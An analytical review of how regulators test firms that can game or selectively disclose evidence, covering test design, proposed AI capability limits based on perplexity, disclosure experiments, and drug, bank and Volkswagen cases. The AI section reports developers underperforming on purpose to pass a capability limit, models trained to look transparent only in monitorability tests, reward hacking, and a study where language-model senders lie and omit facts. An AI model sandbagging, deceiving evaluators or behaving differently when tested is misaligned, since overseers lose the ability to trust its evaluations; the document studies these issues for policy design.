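| Test | Safe products approved | Unsafe products approved | Regulator's average payoff |
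|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 60 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Pass at 60, and approve 82% of lower scores | 100% | 82% | 0.58 |
| Pass at 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Pass at 100, and approve 10% of lower scores | 100% | 10% | 0.91 |

With a pass mark of 60, an unsafe firm can get approval by paying 0.18 to add ten points to its score. Raising the mark to 100 increases that cost to 0.90, which is still less than approval is worth. But if the regulator also approves one in ten products that score below 100, an unsafe firm expects to gain 0.10 by being honest, the same as by cheating, so it has no reason to cheat. A safe firm pays 0.72 to reach 100 and gains 0.28, so it still prefers to falsify its score.

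The regulator should see only whether a product passed, because if it saw the scores, it would refuse any product that scored 50. When a product passes, the regulator is 99.5 per cent sure that it is safe and is willing to approve it. If the prior were only 0.6, approving even one unsafe product in ten would do too much harm. The regulator would then do better to approve 90 per cent of the products that score 100 and none of the others.

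The drawback is that every safe firm spends most of the value of approval on falsifying its score. The regulator's payoff in the table doesn't include this spending, and a regulator that also cared about firms' costs might choose a lower mark. The regulator also needs a good estimate of what cheating costs. If extra points cost half as much, unsafe firms would falsify their scores up to 100 too.

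### Hidden items and random draws

A regulator that can't test for everything also has to decide whether to announce what it will test. Suppose a product can have ten faults, each of which costs the firm 1 to fix, and the regulator can test for two. If the regulator names the two, the firm fixes only those. If it picks two at random, each fault has a one-in-five chance of being tested. With a fine of 5 for each fault found, the firm then fixes all ten, but with a fine of 3 it fixes none.

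With the smaller fine, the regulator can name six faults and test for two of them, chosen at random. Each fault then has a one-in-three chance of being tested, just enough to make fixing it worthwhile, so the firm fixes all six. Lazear (2006) studied this kind of problem. According to Leitner and Williams's summary, he found that announcing in advance which actions the regulator will monitor can help if people respond little to penalties.

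Hiding a fixed set of test items has a similar effect at first, but firms may learn the items from earlier applicants or from their own failed attempts. A random draw stays unpredictable even if firms know the whole pool. But results then depend partly on luck, and the regulator must build a pool large enough that preparing for all of it makes the product safer.

| What firms know | Behaviour it deters | Behaviour it discourages |
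|---|---|---|
| The standard and the test items | Applying with a product that is bound to fail | Work on risks that the test leaves out |
| The standard, but not the items | Preparing for particular questions | Investment by firms that can't predict their result |
| The standard and the pool for a random draw | Preparing for particular questions, even after many rounds | Any safety work, if penalties are too small for the chance of detection |
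| Nothing | Doing just enough to reach the standard | Costly safety work and applications by firms with good products |

The case for complete secrecy is the weakest. In Leitner and Williams's model, the regulator hides the forecast but always announces the pass mark to reassure cautious banks. If it hid the mark too, it would lose this way of encouraging good investments.

### The proposed limits on AI capability

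In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* to propose a published threshold for AI models. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text held back from its training, with lower values meaning better predictions.

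OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He argues that ordinary benchmarks soon go out of date and that nobody may be testing for the abilities that come next. Falling perplexity, he says, has accompanied new abilities for years.

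In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, supported limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor its models. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared standards, more careful developers fall behind. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, which hurt its competitive position.

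Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his own company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code.

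Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The figures for four OpenAI models appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o1 and o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

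Kaplan also warns that developers could easily game the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would instead combine several measures, including benchmarks for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor.

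The two sides are closer than this suggests. Pachocki says one weakness of perplexity is that it doesn't count advances outside pretraining, and OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but they are compatible with using loss as one limit among several.

A developer facing a capability limit gains by making its model look weaker than it is. It therefore has no reason to train the model on the test text, which is a common worry with public benchmarks. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

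Hiding the test text would stop a developer from making its model do badly on only those passages, but it wouldn't stop the trick with the letter Z. To address that trick, Larsen and his co-authors suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. OpenAI produced its published figures with internal code that outsiders can't use to check them.

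Even auditors may disagree about what counts as gaming, for example when a developer changes how it divides text into tokens. Larsen and his co-authors also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the perplexity limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it was relaxed. They still support the limit because it would slow development and developers could amend it as problems appeared.

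Some proposals would limit the computing power that developers spend on making models more capable. This creates a different temptation, to relabel that work as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) respond with a broad definition because they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. This makes relabelling harder but discourages some of the harmless work.

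The milestone for crossing a limit is like most safety tests in that developers want a good score. If they knew the exact test for monitorability, they could train models to behave transparently only in that test, which is a reason to hide or randomise its scenarios. But companies need to know the standard itself to tell which monitoring research would earn them permission to continue, and without that knowledge they have less reason to pay for the research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, so developers still have to agree on these points.

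## Laboratory experiments on disclosure and scepticism

Most of the models discussed so far assume that a regulator draws the right conclusion from what a firm shows, hides or selects. Experiments can test this assumption, because the experimenter knows the truth and can calculate what a careful reader of the evidence should conclude. Typically, one volunteer, the sender, is in the firm's position, and another, the receiver, is in the regulator's.

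### Guessing what silence hides

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling prediction with a simple game. A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it only to the sender, who must either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guesses the number, in steps of one half. Receivers earn more the closer their guess is to the actual number, while senders earn more the higher the guess, regardless of the actual number. If unravelling were complete, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 when the sender said nothing.

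The 324 participants, most of them undergraduates, played 45 rounds each, with partners drawn at random every round. Some kept one role throughout, and others switched roles at random. One group saw the secret number and their own earnings after every round, while the rest saw neither.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
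| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| True average when senders were silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unravelling started with the highest-quality senders but stopped at 2. Many senders with a 2 stayed silent, so receivers would have been wrong to assume that every silent sender had a 1. Even so, receivers overestimated the quality of silent senders, by about half a point when they got no feedback. If a regulator with a hypothetical approval threshold of 2 had relied on the receivers' estimate, it would have approved silent firms even though their true average quality was below the threshold.

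After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants what they thought the other side had been doing. Receivers in the fixed-role group believed that senders with a 2 had reported it only 27 per cent of the time, when the real figure was 42 per cent. They therefore thought that silent senders had middling numbers more often than they did. Senders in the same group judged receivers much more accurately, putting the average guess after silence at 2.27 when it was 2.24. Because that average was above 2, a sender with a 2 was right to stay silent.

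The averages don't show how much receivers differed. Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, and most of the estimates fell near one extreme or the other. Some receivers allowed almost fully for the senders' motives, and others guessed as if silence carried no information.

Feedback nearly eliminated receivers' tendency to guess too high when senders stayed silent. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who were told the true number after each round guessed 1.50 on average after silence, close to the true average of 1.46. Receivers with fixed roles and no feedback guessed 2.18 on average, when the true average was 1.59. Senders in the feedback group also became more likely to report a 2 as the rounds went on.

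Other changes to the experiment had little effect. Receivers who also took turns as senders guessed no better than those who never did. In one extra decision at ten times the usual stakes, receivers fell 9.3 per cent short of the best average payoff they could have earned, compared with 10.5 per cent in ordinary rounds, a difference that could easily be chance. Jin and colleagues also showed some participants how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, which was enough to work out the average withheld number, but their guesses did not fall in the next five rounds.

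A later experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, gave senders two attributes to disclose instead of one. Senders revealed more bad news because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anyone who disclosed only one attribute, but receivers did not become more sceptical.

### Evidence chosen from a larger pool

A firm with many test results can fill its report with good ones instead of staying silent. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) compared these two tactics in an experiment with 414 undergraduates in New York. An urn is red or yellow with equal probability. The sender knows the colour and sees some balls drawn from the urn, each marked A, B, C or D. Balls marked A make up 45 per cent of a red urn and 10 per cent of a yellow one, and the figures for D are reversed. The sender may show the receiver one ball, or up to three, depending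 on the group. The receiver then states the probability that the urn is red, and the sender earns more the higher that probability is.

Receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn. After each round, they also saw all the drawn balls and the urn's colour. The results below come from the last 15 of 30 rounds, when everyone had some practice. The correlations are between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer, so a correlation of 1 would mean that receivers always knew the colour.

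| Balls drawn | Balls the sender may show | Receivers' average overestimate, percentage points | Correlation if receivers had inferred correctly | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 11.7 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 3 | 5.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 3 | 12.1 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Senders with a single ball hid it about a third of the time. Those with 10 or 50 to choose from almost always showed as many as they could and picked good ones. Receivers allowed for this selection. When an A was the only ball drawn, they put the probability of a red urn at 82 per cent on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives. When the A was one of 50 balls drawn, they put it at 64 per cent. If every sender showed the best ball, the correct probability in that case would be almost exactly 50 per cent, because nearly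 any urn yields at least one A in 50 draws.

Across all messages, receivers made about two thirds to four fifths of the correct adjustment for selection. Their mistakes about selected evidence were roughly as large as their mistakes about silence, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

The three-ball groups also provide evidence on the theory that selection can help an evaluator who knows about it. Having senders choose three balls from 10, rather than draw only three and show them all, made their messages more informative, as the theory predicts for this case. But receivers hardly benefited, and the rise from 0.59 to 0.62 could be due to chance. When senders chose from 50 balls, selection destroyed most of the information.

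A minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, which Farina and colleagues attribute to a dislike of deceiving people. When senders could show three balls, this minority made up 9 per cent of those who drew 10 balls and 17 per cent of those who drew 50, and they earned much less than senders who always showed their best. Their restraint made messages more informative than theory predicts. A company may show less restraint than a student playing for a few dollars, because it has much more at stake.

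Compulsory disclosure would have had little effect here. Senders with many balls already showed as many as the rules allowed. For the group with one ball, Farina and colleagues simulated compulsory disclosure and found that the correlation either stayed at 0.32 or rose to 0.34, depending on whether receivers also became better at reading the evidence.

### Approving a project on a researcher's chosen test

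Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, put the receiver (an evaluator) closer to a regulator's position by requiring a yes-or-no decision. They simplified a model by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen. A project covers two sites and works at each with a probability of 50 per cent. An evaluator who approves it earns 100 points if it works at both sites, 50 if it works at one and nothing if it works at neither. An evaluator who refuses it earns a fixed 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earns 100 points from approval and nothing from refusal.

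The researcher tests the project at one site, and the evaluator sees the result. In the first 30 rounds, the researcher chooses the site knowing nothing about where the project works. The project is worth 75 on average after a good result and 25 after a bad one. In the next 30 rounds, the researcher first learns privately whether the project works at one of the sites. The researcher's best strategy is to test at that site if the project works there and at the other site if it doesn't. If the researcher follows this strategy, the project is worth 67 on average after a good result and nothing after a bad one, because a bad result means it fails at both sites.

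Researchers followed this strategy 84 per cent of the time, and a third of them followed it every time. The table gives the approval rates of the 18 evaluators who faced human researchers. "Theory" is the evaluator's best decision if the researcher always follows the strategy.

| Payoff from refusing | Test result | Uninformed researcher: theory | Uninformed researcher: actual approvals | Informed researcher: theory | Informed researcher: actual approvals |
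|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Good | Approve | 92% | Approve | 92% |
| 10 | Bad | Approve | 60% | Refuse | 43% |
| 40 | Good | Approve | 91% | Approve | 90% |
| 40 | Bad | Refuse | 27% | Refuse | 13% |
| 70 | Good | Approve | 51% | Refuse | 46% |
| 70 | Bad | Refuse | 8% | Refuse | 9% |

The researcher's private information should reverse the decision only in the second and fifth rows, so those rows are the clearest test. Approvals fell in both, but by far less than they should have, and Degan and colleagues could not rule out that the declines were due to chance.

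However, some of these approvals were not really mistakes. Human researchers departed from the strategy in about one round in six, so by Degan and colleagues' formula a project with a bad result was still worth about 12 points on average, slightly more than the 10 from refusing. Approving after a good result when refusal paid 70 cost the evaluator only 1.3 points on average, or 13 Canadian cents if the computer later picked that round for payment.

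Another 18 evaluators faced a computer that always followed the strategy, so a bad result proved that the project was worthless. When refusal paid 10, evaluators still approved 37 per cent of these projects, down from 88 per cent when the computer chose the site without private information. When refusal paid 70, approvals after a good result fell from 65 to 46 per cent. Both falls were statistically significant, so evaluators did respond when they could be sure how the researcher behaved, but many didn't respond enough.

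Private information helped the researchers, or at least never hurt them. Their chance of approval rose from 59 to 65 per cent when refusal was worth 40 points and from 29 to 34 per cent when it was worth 70. It stayed at about 76 per cent when refusal was worth 10. With perfectly rational evaluators, private information would have lowered the chance of approval from 50 per cent to zero in the 70-point case.

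Evaluators also gained from facing informed researchers when refusal earned 10 or 40 points, because a bad result from an informed researcher is very revealing. Their average payoff rose from 46.2 to 48.2 points when refusal earned 10, and from 54.2 to 57.3 when it earned 40. When refusal earned 70, their average payoff fell from 69.9 to 68.4, less than the 70 they would have earned by refusing everything. The samples were small, and the rounds with informed researchers always came second, so practice may account for part of the change.

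### Language models as senders and receivers

Researchers have begun to run similar games with language models in both roles. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had one model describe a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another. The sender is given 12 or 24 attributes, half of which the receiver can check. The receiver can make a few checks, each of which lowers its payoff, and then estimates every attribute. Making claims slightly lowers the sender's payoff, and the sender is penalised if a check shows a claim to be false.

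With one pair of models, Mahmud and colleagues also changed how much the receiver could verify. When the receiver could check nothing and claims carried no penalty, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender disclosed, most of the lies disappeared and the sender left out unfavourable attributes instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with full verification and least accurate with none.

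The receivers treated omissions much as the students did. In the 24-attribute games, senders left out attributes that accounted for at least half of the total importance. Yet at least three of the five models, acting as receivers, estimated the missing attributes at about their ordinary average, as if the omissions were uninformative. This is partly reasonable, since a sender might leave out a good attribute to save the cost of claiming it.

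Mahmud and colleagues offer weak evidence for their further conclusion that good senders tend to be bad receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking was strong only as a sender and Gemini 3 Flash only as a receiver, but two other models did well in both roles and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for AI evaluation over 40 monthly rounds. Language models made the decisions for six AI developers, a regulator and four types of funder, while fixed rules governed consumers. The regulator could see published scores, incidents and news coverage, but not the AI systems' true capabilities. Each published score was the developer's best so far on that benchmark.

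In a simulation, Dave and colleagues compared public benchmarks with private ones, which hid their questions and the weight given to each skill. Privacy narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which skills the hidden weights favoured. The size of the gap depends partly on assumptions they set by hand, such as how much consumers care about each skill. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

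Both studies simulated behaviour with language models, so they don't show how regulators behave. They are more directly relevant to an agency that plans to use a model to read firms' applications. Such an agency would need to test whether the model detects what an applicant has left out.

### Whether a specialist agency would do better

The experiments with people isolate how people form beliefs from evidence better than any record of real approvals could. But they lasted an hour or two, paid participants roughly $30 and relied mostly on students. None recruited regulators or other professional reviewers, so the case for or against a specialist agency has to come from indirect evidence.

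Unlike the receivers in these games, an agency can ask a firm what is missing. It can also have statisticians calculate how much to discount a selected result, rather than rely on intuition. And it can commit to a rule, such as crediting firms only with what they have proved, so that decisions depend less on how suspicious a particular reviewer is. That alone could matter a good deal, because Jin and colleagues' receivers differed widely.

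Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, found that receivers in laboratory games also did better when they could see proof of one of a message's two parts than when they could see no proof.

Experience is a less certain advantage. Exact feedback after every decision corrected the receivers' mistakes in the secret-number game, but regulators rarely get such feedback. They may learn of a false approval only years later, and they may never learn of a false rejection because the product never reaches the market. An agency could easily collect statistics about past behaviour, but such statistics did not help Jin and colleagues' receivers, although those receivers had only a few rounds to use them.

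Even prompt feedback may not correct over-optimism when outcomes are partly luck. In Farina and colleagues' experiment, receivers saw the truth after every round but were still too optimistic in the second half. Someone guessing a secret number can see exactly how far off they were once it is revealed, but these receivers probably could not tell from one red urn whether an estimate of 70 per cent was too high. Product safety is more like the urn, since an unsafe product may cause no visible harm for a long time.

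Farina and colleagues told receivers how many balls the sender had drawn, but a regulator often doesn't know how many tests a firm has run. An error of the size they found would be harmful near an approval threshold. In the running example, a regulator that should be 80 per cent sure a product is safe, but overestimates by 10 percentage points, reaches the threshold of 0.9 and approves it. Each such approval causes an average loss of 1, equal to the gain from approving a safe product.

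## Records from drug, bank and vehicle regulation

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher knows what the sender hid, but someone has to discover what a real firm hid, often years later and from a source the firm didn't control. Researchers have done this for antidepressants, bank loans and diesel cars, with a different method for each.

### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application. In the trial's protocol, the company specifies in advance the main outcome and how it will analyse it. The company later submits its results and the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians check the analysis. Doctors learn about drugs mostly from journals, which don't guarantee that a trial has gone through these steps.

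Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004 with the journal articles on the same drugs. They searched for an article on each of the 74 trials. Some of the reviews came from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA had judged a trial "positive" if the drug did better than a placebo on the main outcome. "Questionable" trials mostly failed on the main outcome but had favourable results on several others.

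| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94 per cent. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51 per cent. The 11 articles in the fourth column each presented a different, favourable result as the main one, and nine of them omitted the real main outcome.

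The drugs also looked stronger in print, where their average advantage over placebo (the effect size) was 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data. Roughly 0.06 of that gap arises because some trials were not published. In the FDA's data, those trials averaged only 0.15, while the published ones averaged 0.37. The rest of the gap comes from how the articles reported their results.

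Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 were not positive. Anyone who knew that a trial had finished but could find no article about it should therefore have been about 96 per cent sure that its result was not positive. This is close to what the unravelling argument implies about silence, but drawing the inference required a list of the trials, which the FDA had and most doctors did not.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing results or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so some trials they counted as unpublished had probably appeared in those articles. In their pooled analysis of the FDA's data, each of the 12 drugs did better than placebo. The unpublished trials are therefore evidence that doctors overrated these drugs, not that the FDA was wrong to approve them.

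### Whether trial registration helped

In 2004 a committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials that researchers had registered publicly before starting. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

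The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Of the other 15, journals reported seven accurately as unsuccessful and never published six. The remaining two appeared only in a single article that pooled them, handled dropouts by a different method and reported a significant result. The share of unsuccessful trials reported accurately had therefore risen to 47 per cent, from 8 per cent (3 of 36) in the first study, or 11 per cent (4 of 37) by the follow-up's count. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, a gap half as large as in the first study. The gap disappeared when the follow-up included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

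The follow-up's list of trials gives a registry number for 22 of the 30. All 22 were published, 20 of them accurately. Of the eight trials without a number, six were never published. This is consistent with registration making trials harder to hide, but the sample is small. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may reflect the firms behind that drug more than the effect of registration. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, which may also have made them harder to leave unpublished. Turner and colleagues suggest lawsuits and changing norms among researchers as other possible causes. They also note that the authorities had hardly enforced the 2007 law, leaving more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

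### Drug trials around the significance cutoff

A registry also lets researchers study thousands of results together. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2019) uses 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 trials on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The trials were in phase II, which tests a drug on a fairly small group of patients, or phase III, which uses larger groups and matters most for approval.

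Adda and colleagues found no excess of registry p-values just below the conventional cutoff of 0.05, where they would pile up if companies often manipulated disappointing results to make them significant. By contrast, *Treatment allocation in ophthalmological randomised-control trials (TAO-RCT)* extracted 711 p-values from published trials of eye treatments and found them grouped around 0.05, 0.001 and 0.0001. Some of that grouping may come only from the habit of writing "below 0.001" instead of an exact figure. Careless reporting can also look like manipulation. Adda and colleagues had to remove Colgate Palmolive's trials to avoid a false spike, because the company had entered exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results in the registry, apparently meaning "0.05 or less".

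The researchers found that the share of significant results in companies' trials rose from 45.7 per cent in phase II to 70.6 per cent in phase III. In trials run by universities and public agencies, the share was about 35 per cent in both phases.

Companies could produce such a rise by hiding failures, or honestly, by dropping drugs that did badly in phase II. Suppose, using invented figures, that 45 of 100 drugs get a significant result in phase II, and that companies continue with 40 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Then 18 drugs with a significant result and 11 without one go on, so the share with a significant result rises from 45 to 62 per cent without anyone concealing anything.

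To measure this selective continuation, Adda and colleagues read the protocols of the phase II trials and looked for a later phase III trial of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the chance of continuing to phase III depended on the phase II result, then gave more weight to the phase II trials that were more likely to continue. The reweighted results show roughly what phase III results should look like if companies report everything.

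| Share of significant results, in percentage points | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from phase II to phase III | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Explained by selective continuation | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Unexplained | 3.4 | 18.4 |

For the largest companies, selective continuation explains about 85 per cent of the rise, and the remainder could be chance. For smaller companies it explains 29 per cent, partly because they continue more often after weak results. The number of phase III results from smaller companies also jumps at the cutoff for statistical significance, with more results on the significant side than the pattern just below the cutoff would suggest. Adda and colleagues think some of these firms withheld failures, perhaps because they had less reputation to lose. Secondary outcomes, on which little money depends, show no such jump.

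The estimate assumes that a drug does about as well in phase III as similar drugs did in phase II. This could understate phase III results, because larger trials make a real effect easier to detect, or overstate them, because drugs that were lucky in phase II should do worse the second time. If these two effects balance differently in small and large companies, part of the unexplained 18.4 points has an innocent explanation. The registry can't settle this because it doesn't contain the results that companies failed to enter. The FDA would see those results if the company applied for approval.

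### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the old rules, a German bank generally needed €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to a company, however risky the company was. From 2007, banks could instead use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year, provided supervisors approved each model first. A lower estimate meant that the bank needed less capital.

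Banks moved to the new rules one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and some under the old. It reported a default estimate for both, but the estimate affected its capital only under the new rules. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this overlap to compare estimates with actual defaults at 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

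| Loans from the same 45 banks | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate determined the capital requirement | 1.76% | 2.59% | 8.8% |
| Estimate did not affect the requirement | 2.62% | 2.17% | 7.9% |

The recession after 2008 could explain why defaults exceeded the estimates in the first row, but it should have affected the second row too, and the gap persisted after the economy recovered. Differences between borrowers don't fully explain the gap either. When two banks lent to the same company in the same year and only one bank's estimate counted towards capital, that bank's estimate was typically 22 to 29 per cent lower.

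Comparing loans made before and after the reform gives the same result. Among loans that ended up under the new rules, the gap between prediction and outcome was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans still under the old rules showed no such difference. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. Supervisors would easily have noticed such a cut. Behn and colleagues suggest that loan officers stopped entering unfavourable impressions of new borrowers into the models.

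The understatement was largest where it saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06 per cent and the actual rate was 0.53 per cent. Honest errors would produce some of this pattern, because the lowest estimates would include some that were low by chance. But they wouldn't explain why banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

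Supervisors saw the models, the estimates and eventually the defaults, but they had trouble detecting the bias because they examined models one at a time. In a portfolio of 300 loans with the average rates from the first row of the table, the model predicts about five defaults and about eight occur. If the model were right, chance alone would produce eight or more defaults about one time in six. Behn and colleagues could pool about 238,000 yearly observations, for which the models predicted about 4,200 defaults and about 6,200 occurred.

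Supervisors also couldn't see interest rates. Behn and colleagues worked them out by combining the central bank's loan register with companies' accounts, and found that banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer. This is consistent with banks keeping a second, more accurate estimate for their own use, like the hidden model in Leitner and Yilmaz's theory. This evidence is more limited, though, because the comparison of loans to the same company in the same year uses fewer than 1,700 observations.

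The winner's curse is a more innocent explanation for the low estimates. When several banks honestly estimate the risk of lending to a company, each with some error, the most optimistic bank offers the best terms and makes the loan, so the register fills up with estimates that are too low. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened. But these banks did not charge the low rates that would be expected if they believed their own estimates.

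Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoided some of these problems by studying American syndicated loans, in which several banks share one loan and each reports its own estimate of the risk. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same loan. These banks' estimates were also less closely related to the loan's price, which suggests that they contained less information. A regulator can make this comparison without waiting for defaults. However, it shows only where banks disagree, so it would not reveal a problem if every bank in the syndicate understated the risk by the same amount.

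### Cars that recognised the test

Before selling a new car model in the United States, a manufacturer has to show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets limits on nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. For the diesel cars that Volkswagen sold from the 2009 model year, the evidence came from laboratory tests in which the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds.

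The EPA's notice of violation of September 2015 explains how the cars recognised this test. Software in the engine's computer monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In the laboratory, the speed follows the official sequence and nobody needs to steer. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a road setting that weakened them, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to 10 to 40 times the permitted level.

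The EPA saw accurate measurements of cars that met the limit on the rollers, but not the software's purpose or the cars' emissions on the road. A pass had a likelihood ratio of 1, because a car with this software would pass as reliably as a clean one.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road, using portable equipment. The engineers reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a Californian laboratory.

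Hills, traffic and hard acceleration all raise emissions, so a gap like this doesn't prove that a car has hidden software. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. California's regulator then tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road and found that they still emitted too much. Outside engineers had found the discrepancy, but the EPA and California got Volkswagen to admit what the software did only by making clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

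### Ratings just above a tax cutoff

Manufacturers can also aim at a cutoff without breaking any rule. The American "gas guzzler" tax falls in steps as a car's fuel economy improves. The tax is $1,000 on a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and zero on one rated at 22.5. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car Notches*, found more cars with ratings just above such steps than just below them.

The authorities saw only each car's rating. Sallee and Slemrod looked at many ratings together and showed that manufacturers were aiming for the steps, since there is no engineering reason for more cars to be rated 22.5 than 22.4. But the clustering doesn't show how a car reached its rating. A lighter part or a different gear ratio may have saved a little fuel in ordinary driving, or it may have helped only in the test.

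A carmaker can test a design, adjust it and test it again until it just passes, but a phase III drug trial takes years and the company can't rerun it with small changes. The drug company therefore has much less control over whether its p-value is 0.049 or 0.051. Clustering just past the threshold is most likely where tests are cheap and firms can adjust the product between them. Where a firm can only hide a bad result, researchers should look for missing results instead.

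### Why each case needed a different check

Access to complete data worked for antidepressants because the companies had run informative trials and the problem was in what they published. The same access would not have exposed Volkswagen, because its laboratory readings were genuine. The EPA needed measurements under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test.

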